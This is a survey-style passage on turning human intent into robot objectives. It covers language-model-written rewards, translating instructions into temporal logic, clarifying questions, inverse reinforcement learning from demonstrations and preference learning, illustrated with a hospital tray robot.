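In evaluating their method, RDA, Lee and colleagues measured whether a robot follows its instruction. They told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package, which breaks the instruction. An early RDA policy succeeded every time, but by leaning the robot's torso against the package. GPT-4.1 rated videos of the policy only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 for following the instruction.

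RDA's vision-language model had described the hands as barely touching the package, so it changed the reward to give points for moving the package forward only while both hands touched it. The rating rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. But the instruction contains nothing about hands, and a robot that leans on the package still follows the instruction to stand behind it, keep contact and push. The model had added the hands when it divided the task into steps, presumably because people usually push boxes with their hands.

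Sometimes a single word contains the missing detail. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog that has to trot forward but may earn a high reward for forward movement by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. "Trot" means that diagonally opposite legs move together, so a designer or model with that definition can write a reward for the gait. ROOT records every reward it has tried and comments on the resulting videos. In comparisons on three other gaits, people preferred its results to those of earlier methods 51–63% of the time, a range from almost no preference to a moderate one.

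### When a model judges the video

RDA and ROOT both rely on vision-language models to spot bad behaviour, but these models also make mistakes. In tests by Sadikoglu and colleagues, a panel of three such models rated one earlier method's trot 3.94 out of 5, while software that combined measures of balance, speed, leg coordination and smoothness gave the same policy 0%.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5 as a judge. On poor policies, its completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were. On high-scoring policies, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for humans. The model is therefore least accurate late in a search, when it has to choose between good policies. The paper also found that some camera angles hid the outcome and that some task descriptions were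 inaccurate.

Video feedback can still help. Lee and colleagues added it to the package task and a task with a charger plug, which raised the average instruction rating from 0.35 to 0.82, although another model supplied those ratings. A designer can make the judge more reliable by giving it measurements the camera cannot show, such as contact force.

### From sentences to formulas

Someone can inspect a temporal logic formula without a training run, so translating instructions into one is usually more direct than translating them into a reward function. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) outlines how the translation methods developed. Early programs only identified which standard pattern a sentence matched. Later ones used small language models fine-tuned on pairs of sentences and formulas, which are scarce in specialised fields. Recent work mostly relies on large general-purpose models.

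Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, tested six such models on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model saw two worked examples and translated every requirement five times in separate sessions, which produced 450 formulas. The researchers then judged by hand whether each formula had the right meaning. Averaging their results by difficulty gives:

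| Difficulty | Requirements | Correct at the first try | At least one correct in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 4 | 64% | 83% |
| Hard | 5 | 75% | 90% |
| Very hard | 3 | 66% | 94% |

The models did worst on the medium requirements, mainly because of one sentence that they got right only 17% of the time. Without it, the medium average would be 80%. They got one of the hard requirements right every time because its wording closely followed the formula's structure.

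GPT 5.2 was right on the first try most often (83%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview (81%), Claude Opus 4.5 (75%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (73%), Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B (69%) and GPT 5-mini (63%). Stronger models now exist, so a designer could probably get higher rates today. Several tries help only if someone can recognise the correct formula.

The most frequent errors were:

- leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases)
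- defining a basic statement badly, for example by packing several conditions into one (29)
- writing a formula that can be true when the requirement is violated (23)
- leaving out a temporal connective (18).

Only two formulas had syntax errors. Software can catch those automatically, but the others look like ordinary formulas.

The sentence with the 17% success rate allowed a manual override except under certain conditions. A hospital version might be "staff may recall the robot, except while it is in a lift". The models typically wrote the equivalent of the first formula below, when the exception needs the second:

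$$\Box(\neg\text{lift} \Rightarrow \text{recall allowed}) \qquad\qquad \Box(\text{lift} \Rightarrow \neg\text{recall allowed})$$

The first formula requires the system to allow a recall outside the lift but sets no condition for inside, so it is still true if the system allows a recall there too. Another requirement that caused trouble was that the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen. Many of the formulas for it covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

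Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula in English, and found the explanations useful for difficult cases. They did not test whether people without training in logic could use the explanations to find mistakes.

### One sentence, two formulas

Some sentences have no single correct translation. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, discuss the sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." Suppose a nurse says, "Whenever the lift and the ward door are not working, the robot should eventually call for help." Let *lift* and *door* mean that each is working. Both of these formulas fit:

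$$\Box\big(\neg(\text{lift} \wedge \text{door}) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{call}\big)$$

$$\Box\big((\neg\text{lift} \wedge \neg\text{door}) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{call}\big)$$

They disagree whenever exactly one of the two is out of order:

| Lift | Door | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | No call needed | No call needed |
| Broken | Working | Must call | No call needed |
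| Working | Broken | Must call | No call needed |
| Broken | Broken | Must call | Must call |

If the robot needs both the lift and the door to reach the ward, a fault in either one strands it, so the nurse probably meant the first formula. If they are on alternative routes, the second makes more sense. The translator needs to know the building's layout to choose between the formulas, because neither the sentence nor a better grasp of logic would settle it.

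Andresel and colleagues found several such cases in their tests. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", the expected formula was □♢safe, which requires the system to keep returning to a safe state. Their program produced ♢safe, which requires the system to reach a safe state at least once, and many readers would choose that formula.

Measured accuracy depends partly on whether graders accept more than one reading of a sentence. On 36 difficult sentences, LTLGuard matched the expert's formula in 50.0% of cases, but 63.9% of its answers were correct if graders also accepted other plausible readings, a difference of five sentences. LTLGuard ran on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model that an organisation can host itself. The 50.0% comes from a test in which the researchers had removed stored examples that closely resembled the test sentences. With those examples, the figure was 75.0%.

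The stored examples also determined which reading the model used. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula attached to a similar example, the new translation changed in the same way. A hospital could use this to record its own conventions once, such as what "not working" means when it describes two things together. But a convention nobody remembers choosing could cause the same mistake in every formula.

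Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, translate sentences about what groups of agents can achieve into logical formulas. A sentence such as "Every agent can prevent a breach" could mean that each agent can prevent some breach or that there is one breach they can all prevent. When both readings are possible, their dataset of 1,100 sentences includes a correct formula for each.

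Software can also check a set of formulas for contradictions. LTLGuard checked three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model mistranslated the second as "there is never a request", and the checker reported that this conflicted with the third. The conflict exposed both the translation error and a problem in the original requirements. But a consistency check can't show which of the two formulas for the lift and the door is right, because each is consistent on its own.

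### Asking about the wording

An obvious remedy is to ask the person who wrote the sentence. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vague requirements, which lack a detail the formula needs, from ambiguous ones, which have more than one reading. Its program deals with vagueness first. A fine-tuned model looks for a missing time, number or logical link, and a second model asks about it. The program then adds the answer to the requirement and checks again.

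When a sentence is ambiguous, the program generates several STL formulas from it and translates each back into English. A language model compares the English versions, and the program generates a question about the point on which they differ. For the lift and the door, the question might be whether one fault is enough or both must occur.

Ten people answered the program's questions. Accuracy on one of the two datasets was as follows, with hospital sentences added here to illustrate each type of fault:

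| Fault | Example | ClarifySTL | Best general-purpose model asking its own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing time | "Arrive soon" | 92% | 75% |
| Missing number | "Keep the tray fairly level" | 95% | 77% |
| Missing logical link | "Corridor blocked, call for help" | 94% | 78% |
| Unclear reference | "When the nurse meets the patient, wait for her" | 96% | 82% |
| Two readings of the sentence | "In the next 30 seconds, if someone comes close, slow down" | 93% | 74% |

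The general-purpose models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All of them now have stronger successors, so the gap might be smaller with current models. ClarifySTL also had the advantage of fine-tuning on data from the same sources.

A more important limitation for a hospital is that all ten people had at least three years' experience with STL. They knew why a program would need the start of a time window. Fang and colleagues also asked three computer science students with basic training to look for faults themselves. The students correctly classified 79% of sentences for vagueness and 72% for ambiguity. The study didn't test how well people with no training answer the questions. Clarification also takes time. It averaged 3.7 rounds per requirement, and 6.5 when the researchers replaced the specialised method for asking about vagueness with a simple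 prompt.

Even a good answer can get lost afterwards. In one worked example, a requirement concerns a signal *x*₁ between seconds 10 and 150. If *x*₁ exceeds 0.2, a second signal, *x*₂, must decrease for 30 seconds. The user explains that it should decrease by 0.5, and that the 30 seconds start when *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2. The program then produces

$$\Diamond_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \Rightarrow \Box_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5)$$

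Although the user supplied the right information, the translation checks *x*₂ only during the first 30 seconds of the run. If *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the check ended 70 seconds earlier. The translation also changes "decrease by 0.5" to "stay below 0.5".

### Translation errors and missing information

That mistake is one a better model could avoid, because everything it needed was in the clarified sentence. The same goes for a forgotten "always" or an exception that forbids nothing. Other faults remain however well the model translates:

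| Fault in the tray robot's objective | What could correct it |
|---|---|
| The rule about slowing down near beds lacks an "always" | A better model or a check of the formula |
| "The lift and the door are not working" has two readings | A question to the nurse or knowledge of the building |
| "Keep clear of people" has no distance | A question to the nurse or an existing safety rule |
| Nobody mentioned beds at all | An assumption about what people usually want, or a nurse who sees the robot pass one |

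ClarifySTL detects gaps in a sentence. "Take the tray to the ward within two minutes" has a clear destination and deadline, so even a perfect detector of vague wording would not prompt a question about beds.

A language model can fill some of these gaps from general knowledge, as RDA did when it required both hands on the package. Other methods are designed to do this. ROOT first expands the instruction into a longer description that includes likely failures. DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka, adds a request for stable, smooth motion to every reward search. For the tray robot, a model might reasonably add requirements to slow down beside beds and avoid blocking doors.

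Such assumptions are safest where people agree. Nearly everyone would reject the flailing humanoid, for example. But on the care tasks, the two raters felt highly confident in only 47% of their naturalness ratings, and a model has no obvious way to know which style a particular patient would prefer. An assumption that suits one ward can also be wrong for another. For instance, a robot that slows down beside every bed may deliver an urgent sample too late.

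More capable models should make better guesses, but they may also get better at raising the score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that stronger methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. This remains a hypothesis because the study did not compare weaker and stronger models.

Before training starts, a designer could have the model list its assumptions in plain sentences, such as "the robot may wait up to 20 seconds for a lift". The nurse could then correct the list without reading code or logic. The nurse would catch a wrong assumption more easily than a missing one, because catching a missing one would require noticing that the list contained nothing about beds.

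## What do demonstrations reveal about intent, and what do they leave out?

A nurse who forgets to say that a robot should slow down beside beds will probably still slow down there when steering it. A recording of that drive can therefore contain unstated preferences. Puranic (2024), in *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations*, lists three usual ways to make such a recording. A person can guide the robot's body by hand, steer it with a remote control, or do the task in front of a camera.

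Copying the recorded actions is little help to the robot when the corridor looks different the next day. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for the reward function that the person seems to be maximising, then trains a controller on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three early algorithms for this and recognised the main difficulty, that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

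### Fitting a reward to behaviour

The designer first chooses features, which are measurable quantities such as travel time or metres driven beside a bed. The return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, and the algorithm has to find the weights. Since people don't perform perfectly, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

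$$G(\tau)=\theta_1 f_1(\tau)+\dots+\theta_k f_k(\tau),\qquad P(\tau)=\frac{e^{G(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{G(\tau')}}$$

*f* stands for a feature and θ for its weight. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one whose return is a point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability models would match the demonstrated features. This one has the maximum entropy, so it spreads probability across trajectories as evenly as matching those features allows.

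Suppose a ward is 20 metres long, with beds along the right wall only, and the robot can drive along either wall. A nurse steers it through ten times, keeping left nine times and going right once to get round a trolley. The only feature is the number of metres driven beside beds.

1. With a weight of 0, the model considers both sides equally likely, so it expects 10 metres beside beds on an average trip.
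2. The nurse's average is 2 metres. The difference, 2 − 10 = −8, tells the algorithm to lower the weight.
3. At a weight of −0.11, driving on the right has a return of −2.2 and is a ninth as likely as driving on the left. The model now expects 2 metres, the same as the nurse's average, and the algorithm stops.

With several features, the algorithm adjusts every weight in this way until all the averages match. The model does not include the trolley, so it treats the one trip on the right as chance.

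Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS records and 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On trips not used for training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, so the drivers evidently cared about more than time. However, all the trips came from the same city, so the comparison can't show whether the learned weights would work in another.

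### Two rewards for the same ward

If we add a second feature, the number of metres driven on the right-hand side, it always equals the first in this ward because all the beds are on the right. Any two weights that add up to −0.11 therefore fit the nurse's ten trips equally well. The table compares three such rewards in the original ward and in one with the beds along the left wall.

| Weight for beds | Weight for the right-hand side | Trips past the beds, original ward | Trips past the beds, new ward |
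|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | −0.11 | 10% | 90% |
| −0.055 | −0.055 | 10% | 50% |

The first reward matches what the nurse meant. The second keeps the robot on the left and sends it past nearly every patient. A simple algorithm that starts with both weights at zero finds the third, because it always changes the two weights by the same amount. In the new ward, a robot using this third reward does no better than choosing at random.

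Ziebart and colleagues point out that once the feature averages match, the learned behaviour is as good as the demonstrator's whatever the true weights are. This guarantee holds where the demonstrations took place, and it is also why more trips through the original ward would not reveal which weights are right.

The maximum-entropy model removes one kind of ambiguity. If the reward only had to make the nurse's behaviour optimal, a reward of zero everywhere would work, because every behaviour is optimal under it. In the maximum-entropy model, a zero reward predicts an even split between the two sides, which fits the ten trips badly.

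A demonstration in a different place can resolve the remaining ambiguity. If the nurse keeps right nine times out of ten in the new ward, only the first row of the table fits both sets of trips. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) confirms mathematically that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, and shows how demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. However, a designer who doesn't know which features are confounded may not know which wards to choose. Another option is to keep every reward that fits the demonstrations and act cautiously where those rewards differ, as inverse reward design does for hand-written rewards.

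### Inferring a formula

Demonstrations can also yield a temporal logic formula. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, restrict the search to formulas with three kinds of clause: things that must always hold, things that must eventually happen, and things that must happen in a certain order. For the tray robot, one candidate is

$$\Box\,\text{level}\ \wedge\ \Diamond\,\text{ward}\ \wedge\ (\neg\text{ward}\ U\ \text{kitchen})$$

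The algorithm calculates the probability of each candidate formula given the demonstrations. If all the demonstrations are good, a formula that permits everything fits them perfectly, so the algorithm needs a reason to prefer stricter formulas. Shah and colleagues reason that *n* clauses can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations, so a run rarely satisfies all of them by luck. Each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles the formula's likelihood. A clause that even one good demonstration violates makes the formula very unlikely. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) calls this preference for strict formulas the size principle.

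The preference can turn a coincidence into a rule. If the nurse had kept left on all ten trips, the clause "never drive on the right" would multiply the likelihood by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and so would "never drive beside a bed". Unless the designer had given extra clauses a very low prior probability, the algorithm would adopt both. In the new ward, driving on either side would then break one of the clauses, so the robot couldn't get through. Staff would notice this failure sooner than a robot that sometimes passes too close to patients.

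The inferred formulas were more than 90% similar to the correct ones in both a simulated task and a real task, setting a dinner table. A formula can be that similar and still lack an important clause. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) instead adapts the maximum-entropy model to specifications that a run either satisfies or violates.

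Other methods also use bad examples and look for the shortest formula that accepts the good runs and rejects the bad ones. But if a sensor wrongly reports a tilted tray for one second of a good delivery, no formula that forbids tilting fits the data. To allow for such errors, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider every run that differs from the recording in at most *k* entries and require the formula to fit at least one of them. In their tests, this produced formulas closer to the correct ones than an existing method did.

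The number of possible runs grows quickly with *k*. A recording of five true-or-false facts over 100 steps has 501 versions if *k* is 1 and 125,251 if *k* is 2. Someone also has to choose *k*, and if it is too large, a real spill could be dismissed as a sensor error.

### Rules for what nobody should demonstrate

Bad examples help an algorithm find the limits of acceptable behaviour, but some are unsafe to demonstrate, such as spilling hot soup on a patient. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), a person writes the most important requirements as STL rules, which may be incomplete, and uses demonstrations for the rest. Hard rules cover safety and must always hold, while soft rules cover matters such as speed.

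The person also states which rules depend on which. A rule's weight starts as the total number of rules minus the number it depends on, and a standard function (softmax) then turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1. Suppose reaching the ward depends on keeping the tray level, and the deadline depends on both. The weights start as 3, 2 and 1 and become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two demonstrations might then score as follows, with each robustness value scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

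| Rule | Weight | Careful run | Run that tips the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tray level (hard) | 0.67 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Reach the ward | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Arrive within two minutes | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.46** | **−0.17** |

The algorithm gives rewards to the states along the careful run. In the other run, it penalises only the states where the tray was tipped, because the rest of the route may be good. It then ranks the demonstrations by score and adds up their rewards, giving more weight to the higher-ranked ones. During training, the software also checks each attempt against the hard rules and stops it at the first violation. The controller can therefore learn from a clumsy demonstration without copying its mistakes, and nobody has to demonstrate a spill.

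Puranic and colleagues say that a demonstration that breaks a hard rule gets a negative reward, but a weighted sum doesn't ensure this. If the tray tips only slightly (−0.1) and the other two rules are satisfied by margins of 0.5, the score is +0.10, and the algorithm would reward the moment the tray tipped. They also compare the bonus they add for hard rules during training to potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But they add the robustness value itself, not its change from step to step, so the usual proof doesn't cover their bonus.

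Their method needed far fewer demonstrations than a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

| Task | Maximum entropy | Rules and ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 25 squares | 70 | 3 |
| Grid of 49 squares | 150 | 5 |
| Frozen lake with holes, 64 squares | 800 | 5 |
| Car that must climb a hill | 10–20 | 2–3 |

The comparison is lopsided, because the rules already contain most of the task. On the grids, the rules were to avoid obstacles, reach the goal and do so quickly, whereas the rival method had to infer all this from behaviour. For the lake and the car, a learning algorithm supplied the demonstrations. The results are still encouraging for a designer who can write a few rules and could reasonably ask a nurse for three demonstrations but not 800.

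In the 2021 method, the reward stays fixed once the algorithm has processed the demonstrations, so the controller may not perform much better than the demonstrators. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, update the reward as the controller finds better behaviour. They add up the robustness of all the rules and subtract a penalty for differences between them. A run with robustness values of 3, 0 and 1 has the same total as a run with 2, 1 and 1, but the second scores higher because its values differ less.

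### What a person still has to supply

All of these methods need more than demonstrations:

| Method | What people must add |
|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues | The features and a map of which actions lead where |
| Shah and colleagues | The statements that a formula may contain and software that decides when each is true |
| Fahim and colleagues | The statements, a label of good or bad for each run, and a limit on recording errors |
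| Puranic and colleagues | The STL rules, with their thresholds, and which rules depend on which |

Even with demonstrations, a designer still has to do most of the work of translating an operator's wishes into mathematics. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer no longer has to choose the weights but still has to choose the features. Suppose a nurse demonstrates keeping a robot away from beds. If no feature measures the robot's distance from a bed, no number of demonstrations can teach it to avoid beds. The algorithm will attribute the nurse's behaviour to whichever feature correlates with it, such as the side of the room.

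A nurse can help with part of this by telling the designer what to measure. But that again depends on someone thinking of beds.

### Do people want a machine to act as they do?

An algorithm can only infer a reward if it assumes something about how behaviour follows from preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) consider the true relationship practically impossible to capture in a simple model (*Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The maximum-entropy model treats departures from the best behaviour as random. This is reasonable for a detour around a trolley, but not for a mistake that people make every time. If every nurse jerks the joystick at the ward door, the algorithm has no evidence that jerking is unwanted.

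People may also dislike a machine's behavior even when they behave the same way themselves. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each participant first drove a 9.6-mile route with lane changes, traffic lights and turns. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it.

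Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four test tasks. Yet on each task, 80–93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, and 46–67% failed to identify their actual style. Defensiveness correlated at 0.86 between the style participants preferred and the one they believed was theirs, but at only 0.40 between the one they believed was theirs and their actual style.

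Preferences also depended on the situation. On a task where a slow car forced a lane change, several participants had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and the average choice was *less* defensive than their own driving. One of them complained about a car that left "a lot of room", without realising it was a disguised replay of their own driving.

The sample was small and young, the simulator didn't move, and participants could choose only among four styles. The main statistical test also counted each person's choices on the four tasks as separate observations, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Later work supports parts of the result. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, participants also misidentified their own style and generally rated it lower than two calmer ones. Florida Atlantic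 University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a survey in which people who already trusted self-driving cars were an exception and wanted one that matched their own driving.

An algorithm could recover a driver's reward perfectly and still produce a car the driver doesn't like. A nurse in a hurry may steer the tray robot past a bed at a speed the nurse would find alarming if the robot were driving itself. More demonstrations can't correct this, because they would show the same habit. People can often recognise a ride they like without being able to drive that way, which is one argument for learning from comparisons instead.

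### Asking about what varied

Some features are missing from demonstrations because they are hard to control. In the example of the coffee cup and the laptop, the teacher may have had too much to watch at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, uses the variation between demonstrations to find such gaps. If the cup stays upright every time but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the teacher probably paid attention to the cup and not to the laptop.

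Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that the laptop doesn't matter. The new method treats the variation as a reason to ask:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person would not care about in this task.
2. The software measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it, since a large variation for one feature may be normal for another.
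3. The robot names the feature that the teacher probably neglected and requests more demonstrations that focus on it.
4. The algorithm fits the weights to all the demonstrations, relying on the new ones for the named feature and on the old ones for everything else.

In simulation, the method started with ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features, then added as many as five more. It recovered the reward better than asking about random features did, whichever feature was neglected.

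Merker and colleagues then tested three ways for a real robot arm to ask 12 people for more demonstrations. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. The change in reward is expressed as a fraction of the range between the best and worst test trajectories.

| How the robot asked | Average change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
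| Without guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| After showing what it would do | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| After naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature improved the learned reward, by about 2% of the range. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some people liked seeing the robot's mistake because it gave them something concrete to correct.

Most of the gain came from the special weighting in step 4. Without it, demonstrations that people gave after hearing the feature's name changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the others. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer significant. The robot's question therefore helps mainly because the algorithm can use it to identify what each demonstration is about. The question also affected people. Those who heard the feature's name mostly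 reported focusing on that feature, whereas those who had watched the robot's attempt often misjudged which feature was the problem.

The study leaves the hardest cases open. The researchers always had the robot name the right feature and told participants beforehand that all four features mattered, so nobody was truly indifferent to the laptop. Demonstrations can also leave a gap where they vary little. In the ward with beds on the right, the nurse's trips vary little in either feature, so the robot would have no reason to ask whether the beds or the right-hand side matters. A robot learning from a driver would likewise have no reason to ask about a bad habit that the driver never breaks.

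### Carrying the intent over to new objects

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses the problem that a reward learned with one set of objects may not apply to another. In its main example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Later the robot finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The scrubber looks most like the paintbrush and the toothbrush has the most similar name, but the person would want the clay.

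GIFT gives a language model, GPT-4o, pairs of trajectories from the same scene, one that the person preferred and one from a standard planner. The model describes the purpose that would explain the difference, such as "pack art supplies". It then matches each new object to the training object with the same role, if there is one. Without retraining, the robot scores its plans with the old reward, treating the clay as if it were the paintbrush and ignoring the toothbrush.

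The researchers compared GIFT with other methods on four tabletop tasks (carrying a mug, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a bag and putting things in a drawer), using a pool of more than 50 objects. For each scene, they took 250 pairs of new trajectories and counted how often the reward was higher for the one that a person with the given intent would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by 20% on the bag and drawer tasks, where the same objects could serve different purposes. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by description, or with a language model that was not given the intent. GIFT also chose the right objects on a real robot arm in two of the tasks.

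The simulated preferences came from intents that the researchers wrote themselves, and each intent could be stated in a few words. The robot also received the name of every object, so it didn't have to recognise any. Amin and colleagues note that the language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly. After one demonstration with a paintbrush, "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" are both plausible, but only the first includes the clay.

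A similar method might well solve the problem of the two wards. A language model would probably guess that the nurse was avoiding the patients rather than the right-hand wall. The ten trips fit both explanations, so the guess would come from general knowledge, and it could be wrong in a hospital where all traffic has to keep left. GIFT doesn't yet measure its own uncertainty or ask the user when it is unsure.

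## What do comparisons and yes/no judgments reveal?

Ten trips through a ward with the beds on the right could not show whether the nurse was avoiding the beds or the right-hand wall. The robot could largely settle this with one question, by showing the nurse two simulated trips through a ward with the beds on the left, one along each wall, and asking which is better. The nurse can answer without using a joystick or writing formal logic.

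### From choices to a reward

Preference learning fits a reward function to many such choices. Most methods use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns the difference between two returns into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)}+e^{G(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to a choice between two trajectories. If their returns are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's return is one point higher, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, this rises to 88%.

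The algorithm finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose ten nurses compare a run that slows down beside the beds with one that doesn't and arrives 20 seconds earlier. Eight prefer the slower run. The formula gives 80% when the returns differ by ln(8/2), or about 1.4 points, so that difference is the best fit. In a second pair, the runs differ only in that one arrives 20 seconds earlier, and seven nurses out of ten prefer it. So a 20-second delay lowers the return by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. Slowing down beside the beds must then be worth about 2.2 points, the equivalent of 53 seconds, a number few nurses could have given if asked.

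The calculation works only because the nurses disagreed. If all ten had chosen the slower run, their answers would show that slowing down is worth more than 20 seconds, but not how much more. The model also assumes the two dissenters made a mistake, when they may just care less about the beds.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined if people always choose the run with the higher summed reward. In one example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins some points or loses 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10 points, but people who compare the outcomes rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the win is worth 9 points or 11.

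*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons also leave the reward for each step undetermined. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted preference stays the same. For example, suppose a robot should reach a goal quickly and the true reward is −1 per step. A reward of +1 per step fits the same comparisons, but it makes never reaching the goal the best policy. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments, where runs could differ in length.

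### Choosing the next question

People tire of answering, so many methods choose each pair of runs for the amount they expect to learn from it. A choice between two runs can supply at most one bit of information. The expected amount is

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average over } w \text{ of } H(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

where *w* stands for a candidate set of reward weights and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. It is 1 bit for an even split, 0.47 bits for odds of 90 to 10, and 0 for a certain answer. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for anyone who knew the weights.

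Suppose the robot considers two rewards equally likely, one that penalises driving beside beds and one that penalises driving on the right, each with the weight of −0.11 per metre from the earlier example:

| Pair of trips | If beds matter | If the right-hand side matters | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One along each wall, beds on the right | 90% choose left | 90% choose left | 0 bits |
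| One along each wall, beds on the left | 90% choose right | 90% choose left | 0.53 bits |
| Two almost identical trips | 50% either way | 50% either way | 0 bits |

If the nurse prefers the right-hand trip in the second row, the probability that beds matter rises from 50% to 90%. A second such answer raises it to 99%. Real methods use many candidate weights instead of two, but the calculation is the same.

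### The knife, the cat and the stove

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot identified a feature that its teacher had neglected and requested more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers, Merker, Walker and Bobu, have the robot ask for comparisons instead, so that the person who struggled with the demonstrations does not have to repeat them.

An algorithm that has learned from careless demonstrations may assign high confidence to the wrong weight for a feature the teacher neglected, and ordinary active learning uses its first questions to correct the error. Before the robot asks any questions, Merker and colleagues therefore keep what it learned about features the teacher handled consistently and erase what it learned about neglected ones. They set the expected weight to zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. The robot is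 then most uncertain about the neglected features, so questions about them are the most informative.

They tested this with a robot arm that carries a knife through a kitchen. The arm should stay away from a cat and a stove and should not point the blade at the cat. A mug, a Lego block and a Rubik's cube were distractions. In each of three tests, the initial demonstrations neglected one of the three relevant features. The researchers ran the learning in a simulated kitchen and, after ten questions, executed the highest-ranked trajectories on the real arm.

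| Method | Distance from cat neglected | Distance from stove neglected | Blade direction neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited beliefs | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Edited beliefs, with the neglected feature given | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Unedited beliefs (the standard method) | Passes closer to the cat | Passes closer to the stove | Recovered |
| Random questions | Passes closer to the cat | Passes closer to the stove | Recovered |

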